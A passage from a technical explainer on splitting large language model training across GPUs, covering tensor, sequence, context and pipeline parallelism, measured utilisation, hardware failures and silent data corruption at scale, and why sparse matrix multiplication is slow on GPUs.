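| 768 | 4,096 | 88 | 74 |
| 1,536 | 2,048 | 44 | 74 |

The last doubling of the number of GPUs did not speed up training. Each GPU had half as many tokens to process but transferred the same amount of data, so it ran at half the speed. Newer software overlaps more of the transfer with computation, but each GPU still needs enough tokens to keep it busy during the transfer. With full sharding alone, 2.4 million GPUs would need a batch of almost 3 billion tokens, even if every link were as fast as NVLink.

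Hybrid sharding is a compromise that divides the weights only within a small group of GPUs, preferably one NVLink domain. The GPUs then use the fast links to fetch weights, which they do often, and the groups exchange gradients over the network once per update. However, the weights, gradients and optimiser data of a very large model may not fit in one group.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices themselves. A small product shows what the GPUs have to exchange. Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). GPU A takes the first column of X and the first row of W, and GPU B takes the other column and row. Each multiplies what it has:

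| | First row of the result | Second row of the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU A | 1×5, 1×6 = 5, 6 | 3×5, 3×6 = 15, 18 |
| GPU B | 2×7, 2×8 = 14, 16 | 4×7, 4×8 = 28, 32 |
| Sum, equal to XW | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

Each GPU has a full-sized matrix of partial sums. A sends its second row (15, 18) to B, and B sends its first row (14, 16) to A. Each GPU adds the row it receives to its own matching row, which gives A the finished row (19, 22) and B the finished row (43, 50). This completes the reduce-scatter. They then exchange the finished rows, which is the all-gather. Each GPU has sent four numbers, which matches the general formula of 2(p−1)/p times the size of the result for p GPUs, with p = 2.

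Cutting W into columns avoids the sum. GPU A would multiply all of X by the column (5, 7) and get 19 and 43, which are already final. Megatron-LM, the method and software that NVIDIA introduced in 2019, combines the two cuts. It splits the first matrix of the feed-forward network by columns, so each GPU can apply the nonlinear function to final numbers. It then splits the second matrix by rows, and a single all-reduce adds up the output. Attention works the same way, with different heads on different GPUs, so the forward pass needs two all-reduces per layer. The backward pass needs two more. Each of the four covers Td numbers, so each GPU sends 8Td(p−1)/p numbers per layer.

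Dividing this traffic by the arithmetic shows when it becomes a problem. A layer with 12d² weights needs 72d² FLOP per token, shared among p GPUs, and each GPU sends 16d(p−1)/p bytes per token. The ratio of transfer time to arithmetic time is therefore

2(p−1)F/(9dB).

This time the number of tokens cancels out, so a larger batch does not reduce the transfer time relative to the arithmetic, but a wider model does. For a width of 16,384 on GB300s, the transfers take 11% as long as the arithmetic with 8 GPUs on NVLink, 113% as long with all 72, and 101% as long with 8 GPUs connected only by the network.

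These transfers are also hard to overlap with computation, because the all-reduce needs the output of the multiplication before it and the next step needs the result of the all-reduce. Software can overlap them only by cutting the multiplications into smaller pieces, which lowers their arithmetic intensity. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend using tensor parallelism only up to the number of GPUs in a server. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model with tensor parallelism across two servers and reached about 5 TFLOP/s per V100, less than 5% of the chip's peak. When tensor parallelism is overused, a profile shows a communication kernel after every few multiplications, with the tensor cores idle while it runs.

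Larger groups can reduce traffic by cutting each matrix along both dimensions, so that every GPU holds a rectangular block. GPUs in the same row of blocks then add up one set of partial results, and GPUs in the same column add up another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that with roughly square blocks, each GPU sends about 8Td√(f/(dp)) numbers per feed-forward network, where f is the network's inner width. This amount is inversely proportional to the square root of p, whereas under the one-dimensional cut it barely changes as the group grows. If f is 4d, the two layouts send equal amounts at 8 GPUs. With 64 GPUs arranged 16 by 4, the two-dimensional layout sends 43% as much as the one-dimensional layout. But arithmetic per GPU falls faster than traffic, in proportion to p, so the two-dimensional layout only postpones the point at which communication dominates.

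### Cutting along the sequence

Tensor parallelism divides only part of the activation memory among the GPUs. Every GPU in the group carries out the normalisations and other small steps between the matrix multiplications for all the tokens. These steps account for 10 of the 34 bytes in the formula for activation memory. With eight GPUs and selective recomputation, each GPU stores 10 + 24/8 = 13 bytes per token and unit of width, 10 of which are duplicated across the group.

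Sequence parallelism, which Korthikanti and colleagues introduced, gives each GPU only some of the tokens during these steps, which cuts the 13 bytes to 34/8, or 4.25. It splits each all-reduce into a reduce-scatter, which leaves each GPU with finished results for its own tokens, and an all-gather, which collects the results again before the next multiplication. The small steps run between the two. The traffic is the same except for one more all-gather in the backward pass, which recovers an input that the GPUs did not store in full. Fan and colleagues count this as 1.25 times the original traffic. The extra transfer can run alongside other calculations, and in Korthikanti and colleagues' test, a layer became slightly faster overall because the GPUs no longer duplicated work in the small steps.

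Context parallelism splits the sequence among GPUs for the whole layer. The GPUs can multiply by weights without exchanging activations, because this operation treats each token separately, but they must exchange keys and values for attention, because a token may need those of any earlier token. AMD's *Parallelism strategies for distributed training* describes ring attention as a common pattern, in which each GPU keeps its own queries and passes blocks of keys and values to its neighbour until every block has reached every GPU. Each GPU sends up to 2Td numbers per layer in the forward pass, and fewer in models whose attention heads share keys and values. The GPUs also need the same weights, so they combine their gradients as in data parallelism.

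Developers use context parallelism mainly for sequences whose activations would not fit on one GPU. Fan and colleagues lengthened their sequences from 8,000 to a million tokens on 512 GPUs, spreading each sequence over more GPUs to keep about 8,000 tokens on each. At a million tokens, a sequence occupied 128 GPUs in two NVLink domains. The GPUs did no arithmetic during 99.8% of the time they spent on context-parallel transfers, a clear sign that the fast links within a domain were no longer enough. Speed per GPU was 30% lower than with short sequences, partly because of the transfers and partly because attention had grown from 3% to 64% of GPU activity and ran in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit.

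### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a stage of a few consecutive layers. Each stage sends its output to the next and later receives a gradient back. These messages are few, and each goes from one GPU to one other. In a ten-layer stage spread over eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, each GPU sends 70Td numbers within the stage. The eight GPUs can split the output, so each sends only Td/8 numbers to the next stage and Td/8 back to the previous one. Pipeline parallelism is therefore well suited to the slower network.

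Its main cost is idle time. If the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would be working at any moment. GPipe, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, cuts the batch into microbatches that follow one another. With three stages and four microbatches, A to D, the forward pass looks like this:

| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | A | B | C | D | idle | idle |
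| Stage 2 | idle | A | B | C | D | idle |
| Stage 3 | idle | idle | A | B | C | D |

The last of P stages waits P−1 slots for the first microbatch to arrive and then works for m slots, one per microbatch. The backward pass is the mirror image. Every stage has the same amount of work, so each is idle for the same share of the time, which engineers call the pipeline bubble:

bubble = (P−1)/(P−1+m).

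Idle time is 2/6 of the total time in the diagram and 7/39, or 18%, with 8 stages and 32 microbatches. Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the useful time instead, which gives 7/32, or 22%, for the 8-stage schedule.

Using more microbatches shrinks the bubble, but under GPipe's schedule it also takes more memory, because a stage finishes all m forward passes before it starts any backward pass and has to store activations for every microbatch. The one-forward-one-backward schedule (1F1B) starts each backward pass as early as possible, then alternates forward and backward passes. The bubble is the same size, but a stage never stores activations for more than P microbatches, which is 8 instead of 32 in the example. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (Barley, Leis and colleagues, 2026) found that the two schedules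 also had equal running times in simulations that included communication, and that 1F1B had a lower memory peak. With 1F1B, the first stage still stores activations from 1/P of the layers for P microbatches, which is as much as the full model produces for one microbatch. Adding stages therefore reduces the memory for weights but not the peak for activations.

Interleaving shortens the bubble, the time GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Each GPU takes several short groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long group, and every microbatch passes through the GPUs several times. With four groups per GPU, each time slot is a quarter as long, so the pipeline fills and drains in a quarter of the time. For P = 8 stages and m = 32 microbatches, the bubble falls to (P−1)/(P−1+4m) = 7/135, or about 5% of the total time. However, the stages exchange four times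 as many messages, and the first stage needs about 22% more activation memory.

These formulas assume that every stage takes equally long. The embedding and output layers make the stages uneven, and so does mixing different kinds of layer. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports that this imbalance causes bubbles of up to 30% in existing interleaved schedules. Fan and colleagues profiled a run with 4 stages, fourfold interleaving and 16 microbatches. The formula gives a bubble of 4.5% for this setup, but the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting. The last stage had 20% more computation than the average, which limited the others to its speed. If a profile shows much more waiting than the formula predicts, engineers should rebalance the layers before they add microbatches. The number of stages can't exceed the number of layers, since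 each stage needs at least one.

### Zero-bubble schedules

A layer's backward pass involves two multiplications, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradients of its weights. The previous stage needs only the input gradient, and the weight gradients are not needed until the optimiser runs. The usual schedules do both multiplications together, which keeps the previous stage waiting. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) send the input gradient on immediately and compute the weight gradients when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

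If each of P pipeline stages takes time F for the forward pass of one microbatch, B for its input gradients and W for its weight gradients, the 1F1B schedule leaves each GPU idle for (P−1)(F+B+W) per update. Another schedule with the same peak memory reduces the idle time to (P−1)(F+B−W), which is a third as much when F, B and W are equal. A schedule that uses about twice the activation memory reduces it to (P−1)(F+B−2W), which is zero when the three times are equal.

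The last schedule needs many microbatches because the first stage can't begin a backward pass until its first microbatch has gone through all P stages and come back through P−1 of them. Filling that time takes 2P−1 forward passes, counting the first. Eight stages therefore need at least 15 microbatches, and Qi and colleagues say 3P, or 24, is typically enough in practice. That is far fewer than the 693 that 1F1B would need to reduce its bubble to 1%.

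Real operations take different amounts of time, so Qi and colleagues also wrote a program that uses measured times to search for a good schedule. For two models on 8 stages with 32 microbatches, they calculated bubbles of 19–20% with 1F1B, 6–8% with interleaving and less than 0.5% with their best schedule. In actual runs on up to 32 A100s, their schedules were up to 23% faster than 1F1B with similar memory and up to 31% faster with more memory. They also had to remove a pause at the end of each batch, when all stages normally check the combined gradients for errors and excessive size. Each stage instead updates its weights without waiting for the check, and undoes the update in the rare cases where the check fails.

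The memory requirement is the main obstacle for large models. *RoundPipe* notes that splitting the backward pass also conflicts with recomputing activations, the usual way to save memory. A later design by Qi and colleagues arranges the pipeline in a V, so each GPU holds one group of layers from each half of the model. It needs no more activation memory than 1F1B and has no bubble if the forward pass and the two parts of the backward pass take equal time. With their measured times, a bubble of 2–7% remained.

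Other schedules, such as DeepSeek's DualPipe and the older Chimera, send microbatches through the stages from both ends. According to *BSIPipe* (2026), Chimera doubles the memory for parameters. In simulations by Barley and colleagues, Chimera was faster mainly with few microbatches and good links, and communication sometimes cancelled the advantage that the bubble formula predicted. Pipelines can also avoid the bubble by never stopping between batches, but then some microbatches use outdated weights, which changes the training itself.

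### Why combining methods works better

Multiplying T tokens by a weight matrix involves three lengths: the number of tokens, the input width and the output width. Data parallelism cuts the first, and tensor parallelism cuts one or both of the others. Call the lengths I, J and K, and the number of pieces along each n_I, n_J and n_K. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that the forward and backward passes together move

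2[JK(n_I−1) + IK(n_J−1) + IJ(n_K−1)]

numbers between GPUs. Each term is an all-reduce like the one in the small example: cutting one length leaves partial sums in a matrix formed by the other two.

For a fixed number of GPUs, the total is close to its lowest when each GPU's share of the work is shaped like a cube, as with traffic to HBM. The next table applies the formula to a multiplication with all three lengths equal to 16,384, in 16-bit numbers on 64 GB300s in one NVLink domain. At 1,060 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 0.39 milliseconds in every row.

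| Pieces along the three lengths | Data sent per GPU | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 × 1 | 1.06 GB | 1.17 ms |
| 8 × 8 × 1 | 0.23 GB | 0.26 ms |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 0.15 GB | 0.17 ms |

If the work is split along only one dimension, either the tokens or one side of the matrix, the GPUs spend three times as long on transfers as on arithmetic. Splitting it along the tokens and both sides of the matrix reduces the traffic by a factor of seven, and the transfers could then fit within the time the arithmetic takes.

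Pipeline parallelism also splits the model by depth, into stages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also worked out that a large cluster's total traffic is lowest when the number of model copies and the number of stages each grow with the fourth root of the number of GPUs, and the size of the tensor-parallel group grows with the square root. With 16 times as many GPUs, a run would have twice as many copies, twice as many stages and tensor-parallel groups four times as large. Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs.

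That calculation treats all links as equally fast. In a real cluster, tensor parallelism can't extend much beyond the NVLink domain, so the other methods must divide the remaining work, and they draw on the same batch of tokens. In the example run, 2,300 copies of the model would each receive about 7,000 tokens per update, less than one sequence of 8,192. A zero-bubble pipeline with 8 stages needs at least 15 microbatches, and in the schedules described here each microbatch contains at least one whole sequence, so each copy needs at least about 123,000 tokens. A batch of 16 million tokens would therefore be enough for only 130 copies, each spread over more than 18,000 GPUs.

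## Choosing a layout and checking it against measured runs

Engineers can divide one copy of a model among 18,000 GPUs in thousands of ways. They narrow the options by making the decisions in a fixed order, then measure whether the resulting layout keeps the GPUs busy.

### The order of decisions

Placement comes first, because the heaviest traffic has to go over the fastest links. Tensor and expert parallelism belong inside an NVLink domain, while pipeline messages and gradient sums can cross the slower network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster spread over several buildings. Compared with GPUs in the same rack, the delay was 7 times higher between nearby racks, 15 times higher between zones of a building and 30 times higher between buildings. Each copy of the model was therefore kept in one building,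 so that only gradients travelled between buildings.

Engineers then shard the model until it fits in memory with room for activations. For their 2-trillion-parameter model, Fan and colleagues cut most ordinary weight matrices into 64 pieces, held by GPUs in the same 72-GPU rack. Because the experts contain most of the parameters, the team spread each copy of them over 512 GPUs in eight racks. Finer cuts save less and less memory. In MXFP8, every piece must contain whole blocks of 32 rows. A 512-row matrix cut into 64 pieces would need padding to four times its size, so the team left such small matrices whole.

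The remaining memory limits the size of the microbatch. On 256 GB300s training a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, processing two sequences at a time instead of one raised speed from 601 to 944 TFLOP/s per GPU and memory use from 169 to 247 GB. The same change slowed a pipelined layout of the model from 743 to 698 TFLOP/s per GPU, because it left fewer microbatches to fill the pipeline. The pipelined layout was faster with one sequence at a time but slower with two, so engineers have to tune the microbatch size separately for each layout before comparing them.

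The last step is to measure exposed communication, the time a GPU spends transferring data while it calculates nothing. Total communication time is a poor guide because a transfer that runs alongside arithmetic may add almost nothing to training time. Fan and colleagues compared their software with Megatron-FSDP, another NVIDIA program for sharded data parallelism, on the same DeepSeek-based model. On 256 GPUs, their software trained 1.25 times as fast, and 20% of the time it spent fetching weights in the backward pass was exposed, compared with 80% for Megatron-FSDP. On 1,024 GPUs, with the same work per GPU, it trained 1.55 times as fast. Megatron-FSDP's exposed time had risen from 0.34 to 1.26 seconds per step, so a profile taken on 256 GPUs would have missed most of that delay.

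Calculated times cannot replace such measurements. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that performs real transfers but replaces the arithmetic with pauses of a length calculated from the roofline model. On one server with eight GPU units, a PyTorch training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark.

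### Generalized tensor parallelism

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues published a scheme that describes five common methods for dividing work among GPUs in the same terms. A layer multiplies a matrix of activations, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights. For each matrix, engineers decide how to split it among GPUs and whether a GPU should gather missing pieces just before the multiplication.

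| Method | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Every GPU stores them all | Each GPU has its own sequences |
| Context parallelism | Every GPU stores them all | Each GPU has part of every sequence |
| Tensor parallelism | Each GPU stores and uses one part | Every GPU stores all the tokens |
| Tensor with sequence parallelism | Each GPU stores and uses one part | Each GPU stores some tokens and gathers the rest |
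| Sharded data parallelism | Each GPU stores one part and gathers the rest | Each GPU has its own tokens |

A layout can also mix these choices, for example by cutting a matrix in two for tensor parallelism and storing each half in pieces on several GPUs.

This description led to a change in scheduling. Software for sharded data parallelism usually gathers all the weights of a transformer layer before starting that layer. Fan and colleagues' software gathers weights separately for each multiplication, so each multiplication waits only for its own weights. It also requests expert weights one layer ahead, because they arrive over the slower network, and bundles small transfers needed by the same multiplication. Without these three measures, training was 20% slower on the DeepSeek-based model and 6% slower on a shortened version of their own model.

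The scheme also gives a formula for the number of GPUs, t, that should split a matrix by tensor parallelism. With a larger t, each GPU gathers fewer weights but exchanges more activations, since it works on the tokens of all t GPUs. Take a feed-forward network with width h and inner width h', and let each GPU contribute s tokens. If the weights travel at bandwidth B_c and the activations at B_t, the transfers for one microbatch take approximately

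6hh'/(t·B_c) + 5sht/B_t.

This total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

t* = √(1.2·(h'/s)·(B_t/B_c)).

For the 2-trillion-parameter model, h' is 10,240 and s is 8,192, so h'/s is 1.25. If activations and weights use links of equal speed, t* = √1.5, or about 1.2. If activations use NVLink and weights use the network, the bandwidth ratio is 9 to 1 and t* = √13.5, or about 3.7. Tensor parallelism is therefore not worthwhile when the weights stay within the rack, but when they cross the network, splitting each matrix among about four GPUs would reduce transfer time.

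Fan and colleagues used t = 1 in their large runs, even though the expert weights crossed the network. The formula leaves out overlap. Software can fetch weights in advance, but it has to wait for activations. The formula also assumes all values take the same number of bytes. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit gradients and activations, the 1.2 becomes 0.8 and the two results fall to 1 and 3.

A small number of tokens per GPU has the opposite effect. In the example run, with a batch of 16 million tokens, s is only about seven. Even at equal bandwidths, t* would then be 106 for a feed-forward network with an inner width of 65,536, more GPUs than an NVLink domain contains.

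### Results on 12,288 GPUs

There are two ways to test how well a layout scales. In a weak-scaling test, the batch grows with the number of GPUs, so each GPU keeps the same amount of work. In a strong-scaling test, the batch stays the same and each GPU has less to do. Fan and colleagues ran both on the full 2-trillion-parameter model, with sequences of 8,192 tokens. (One EFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.)

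| GPUs | Tokens per update | TFLOP/s per GPU | Total EFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 34 million | 1,079 | 4.4 |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 1,084 | 8.9 |
| 6,144 | 101 million | 1,156 | 7.1 |
| 12,288 | 101 million | 1,060 | 13.0 |

With one sequence per GPU, each GPU kept 98.2% of its speed when the number of GPUs rose from 4,096 to 12,288. This is the weak-scaling efficiency. With the batch size held fixed, doubling the number of GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 made training 1.83 times as fast, a strong-scaling efficiency of 91.7%.

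We can infer little about the example run from the weak-scaling result. A batch of 101 million tokens is already six times the largest that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With one sequence per GPU, 2.4 million GPUs would process 20 billion tokens per update, and the run would have only about 13,000 updates. If such a batch is too large to be useful, the example run depends on strong scaling, which was less efficient even over a single doubling.

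Fan and colleagues also compared their method with a tuned pipeline recipe on the DeepSeek-based model. On 256 to 1,024 GPUs, their method was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast but used 29–48% more memory. The pipeline was slower mainly because its uneven stages left the first stage idle for 29% of each step. Larger batches reduced this idle time, and the new method's speed advantage fell from 26% to 16% as the batch grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 sequences. The shortened model's 30 layers are also harder to divide evenly than the full model's 61, which may have put the pipeline at a disadvantage.

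On 512 GPUs, speed fell from 1,258 TFLOP/s per GPU with 8,000-token sequences to 1,018 with 256,000 tokens and 883 with a million, a total loss of 30%. Almost two thirds of the drop had occurred by 256,000 tokens, when each sequence still fitted within one rack, so the slower network between racks was not the main cause.

### Whether utilisation has improved

The run on 12,288 GB300s reached 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 21% of the chip's FP8 peak and 42% of its BF16 peak. The BF16 percentage can be compared with older runs, which used 16-bit arithmetic. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model with Megatron-LM on 3,072 A100s at 163 TFLOP/s per GPU (502,000 TFLOP/s in total), or 52% of the peak. However, they counted the second forward pass that recomputes activations, which is a quarter of the arithmetic. Without it, the useful speed was about 123 TFLOP/s per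 GPU. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and reported a utilisation of 38–43%.

| Run | GPUs | Useful TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of peak for the format used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 123 | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 380–430 | 38–43% | 38–43% |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | 12,288 GB300s | 1,060 | 42% | 21% |

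Utilisation has fallen by about half when measured against the peak for the number format in use, but has hardly changed against the 16-bit peak. Useful speed per GPU still rose almost ninefold in five years because chips got faster, even though developers left more of their capacity idle. Some of the fall in utilisation is because the 2026 run trained a mixture of experts, while the other two trained dense models.

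The largest published measurement appears to be from Salpekar and colleagues, who trained a dense model with several trillion parameters on 98,304 H100s in a single short run. They reached about 450 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 46% of the BF16 peak, or 23% of the FP8 peak if they used 8-bit arithmetic. They also say that developers have used up to about 200,000 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes the software Meta built to connect such clusters for its Llama 4 models.

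The example run would need 2.4 million GPUs, about 25 times as many as Meta's test used. It would need a total speed of 2,570 EFLOP/s, 58 times the about 44 EFLOP/s that Meta's GPUs delivered. The second ratio is larger because the calculation assumes faster chips.

### Failures

Utilisation figures usually describe a run while everything is working. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

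Reliability has improved since then. On a later job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones for Llama 3.1 405B. Training made progress 95–97% of the time. Faulty HBM caused 23% of the interruptions, and devices attached through PCIe, the connection between components inside a server, caused 18%. ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time, partly by keeping spare machines ready and saving the training state at every step.

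Larger jobs lose more time to failures, which are more frequent and take longer to repair. All the GPUs normally take part in every update, so one failure stops them all. The software must then replace the faulty machine, reconnect the GPUs, load the last saved state and repeat the lost work. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and that a full recovery took up to 10 minutes. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If each recovery took 10 minutes, training would make progress for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

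Their remedy is to keep training the other copies of the model when one fails. The test on 98,304 GPUs used 12 copies, each on 8,192 GPUs. The 11 healthy copies leave the failed one out of the gradient sum while it restarts. The returning copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the next sum. It then applies the same update as the others, so all 12 copies are identical again.

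With a complete stop of 3 minutes and another 7 minutes on 11 copies, the effective training time would be

(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%.

Two inputs to this calculation are uncertain. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately stopped one copy, the others paused for about three minutes, and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The calculation's total of three minutes seems to depend on two later fixes that they had not yet tested at full size. Failures may also be less frequent than the calculation assumes. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure only every 50 minutes, assuming eight per server. Effective training time would then be 80% with full restarts and 93% with the new method.

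Leaving out a copy also changes the amount of text in each update. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on models with 3 billion active parameters, using 256 GPUs and up to three missing copies at a time. They found no lasting difference in loss.

With 2.4 million GPUs, a failure would occur about every two minutes at the rate from the 32,000-GPU job, and every 45 seconds at the rate expected for 100,000 GPUs. A system that stopped for three minutes after each failure would make almost no progress. The example run would need GPUs that fail far less often, or software that removes a failed group with hardly any pause. The estimate of 2.4 million GPUs also assumes no time is lost. If training made progress 90% of the time, the run would need about 2.7 million.

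### Slow machines

A machine that slows down without failing can hold up every other GPU, because they all wait for its results. *Holmes*, a study of tens of thousands of GPUs, found that some training steps took more than twice as long as normal, and that these steps wasted more time than failures did. In *ARGUS*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent (2026) calculated that slow steps wasted 7% of the compute in a job on 4,096 GPUs. Their monitoring system times individual kernels and compares GPUs that should be doing identical work. It ran for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs and slows training by less than 2%. According to *GUARD*, the usual health checks often miss slow machines because they mainly test whether the hardware works correctly.

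Training jobs often run slowly for reasons other than hardware. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 jobs that ran at ByteDance in early 2024. They simulated how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had always taken equal time, and found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than their simulated versions. The main causes were uneven pipeline stages, microbatches with different mixtures of long and short sequences, and garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free unused memory.

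Lin and colleagues did not find that larger jobs slowed down more, but only 3.6% of their jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more. Uneven stages would slow a job of any size, while rare, random delays would affect a larger share of steps as the number of GPUs grows. If each GPU had a one-in-a-million chance of a delay in any step, delays would affect about 1% of steps on 12,288 GPUs, 9% on 98,304 and 91% on 2.4 million.

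### Wrong results without an error message

Some faulty GPUs keep running at full speed but occasionally produce wrong numbers, a problem called silent data corruption. An error in one gradient reaches every copy of the model at the next all-reduce. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of its Llama 3 run to such errors and that Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini. On Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, wrong or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

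Most of these errors do not stop the run. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored ByteDance jobs of around 10,000 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three had caused a visible failure. One of their tests adds up each row of a product AB and compares the totals with A multiplied by the row sums of B, which should match apart from rounding. If they differ too much, the software repeats part of the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, for example in a pipeline bubble. Another test checks that activations the run already recomputes match the originals bit for bit. Checking only a sample of the multiplications kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

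Testing GPUs before a run is not enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, reports that standard stress tests miss over 60% of such GPUs because the errors often appear only with particular data. About 40% of the cases emerged around a year after installation.

Lei and colleagues found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 2.4 million GPUs would have one about every 50 minutes, or roughly 2,700 in three months. Removing faulty GPUs reduces the rate. Of the 18 incidents, 13 came in the first half of the monitoring period and 5 in the second. At the second-half rate, the example run would still have an incident about every hour and a half.

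## Why multiplying sparse matrices is slow on GPUs

The estimate of 2.4 million GPUs for the example run assumes dense matrices, where the GPUs multiply by every weight. If 90% of the weights were zero, skipping them could in theory reduce the number of GPUs needed to about 240,000. In practice, a GPU usually takes longer to find and skip scattered zeros in such a matrix than to multiply by them.

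### Multiplying a small sparse matrix

Compressed sparse row (CSR) form is the usual way to store a matrix whose zeros follow no pattern. Let the matrix A have the rows (0, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 3, 4), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0). CSR stores three lists:

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Non-zero values, row by row | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Column of each value | 2, 1, 3, 4, 3 |
| Position in the lists where each row starts | 1, 2, 5, 5, then 6 for the end |

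Rows 3 and 4 both start at position 5, which means that row 3 is empty. To multiply A by a dense matrix B with the rows (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), a GPU goes through A row by row:

- Row 1 has one value, a 2 in column 2. The GPU fetches row 2 of B and doubles it, which gives (6, 8).
- Row 2 has three values, so the GPU fetches three rows of B: 1×(1, 2) + 3×(5, 6) + 4×(7, 8) = (44, 52).
- Row 3 has no values, and the result is (0, 0).
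- Row 4 has a 5 in column 3, which gives 5×(5, 6) = (25, 30).

This takes 10 MACs, compared with 32 for the dense method. Memory shrinks less because each non-zero value is stored with a column number. The three lists hold 15 numbers, only one fewer than the full matrix. In a large matrix with 16-bit values and 16-bit column numbers, CSR takes 4 bytes per non-zero value, while the dense form takes 2 bytes per entry. CSR saves memory only if more than half the entries are zero. At 90% zeros, it takes a fifth of the memory of the dense form, although it stores only a tenth of the values.

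Time is harder to save. The GPU has to read a column number from memory before it can fetch the corresponding row of B. The rows it fetches are scattered, and neighbouring rows of A may need entirely different rows of B, as rows 1 and 2 do here. A dense multiplication, by contrast, loads a tile of B into SRAM once and uses it for many rows of A. The work is also uneven. Row 2 needs three times as many MACs as row 1, and threads with short rows have to wait for those with long ones.

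Tensor cores are poorly suited to matrices with scattered zeros because they multiply whole blocks and can skip a block only if all its entries are zero. If each entry independently has a 90% chance of being zero, the chance that a 16×8 block is all zeros is 0.9^128, or about one in 700,000. Kernels for such matrices have therefore traditionally used the GPU's ordinary cores, which handle individual numbers but are much slower.

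### What ordinary cores achieved

Gale, Zaharia and colleagues (2020) set the standard baseline for this approach in *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning*. They collected 3,012 sparse weight matrices from 49 image and translation models. Compared with sparse matrices from scientific computing, these had longer rows and 25 times less variation in row length, which makes the work easier to divide evenly. Their kernel starts the longest rows first and groups rows of similar length. In a test with uneven rows, it ran at 96.5% of its speed on a perfectly balanced matrix, compared with 47.5% without these two steps.

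On a V100, the kernel was on average 3.58 times as fast as cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for sparse matrices. Its best speed was 4.29 TFLOP/s, which is 27% of the ordinary cores' 32-bit peak but only 3.4% of the 125 TFLOP/s that the V100's tensor cores can reach on dense 16-bit matrices.

Gale and colleagues also reported whole models that ran 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as dense ones and used up to 12.8 times less memory. The 1.2 figure is for image classifiers with 90% of the weights removed from most layers, and these classifiers took ten times as long to train. The 2.1 and 12.8 figures are for a small image-generating transformer that skipped most of its attention scores, so they don't measure the effect of sparse weights. All the dense models in these comparisons ran in 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor cores.

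This kernel's lead over NVIDIA's cuSPARSE library depends on the matrices and the software version. In a later benchmark on matrices that describe graphs, *Insum* (2025) found the kernel only 1.09 times as fast as cuSPARSE on average, and no kernel was fastest on every matrix.

### The break-even point on an H100

Suppose a sparse kernel does useful arithmetic at a rate R_s and a dense kernel at a rate R_d. The sparse kernel is faster if the share of zeros is above

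s = 1 − R_s/R_d.

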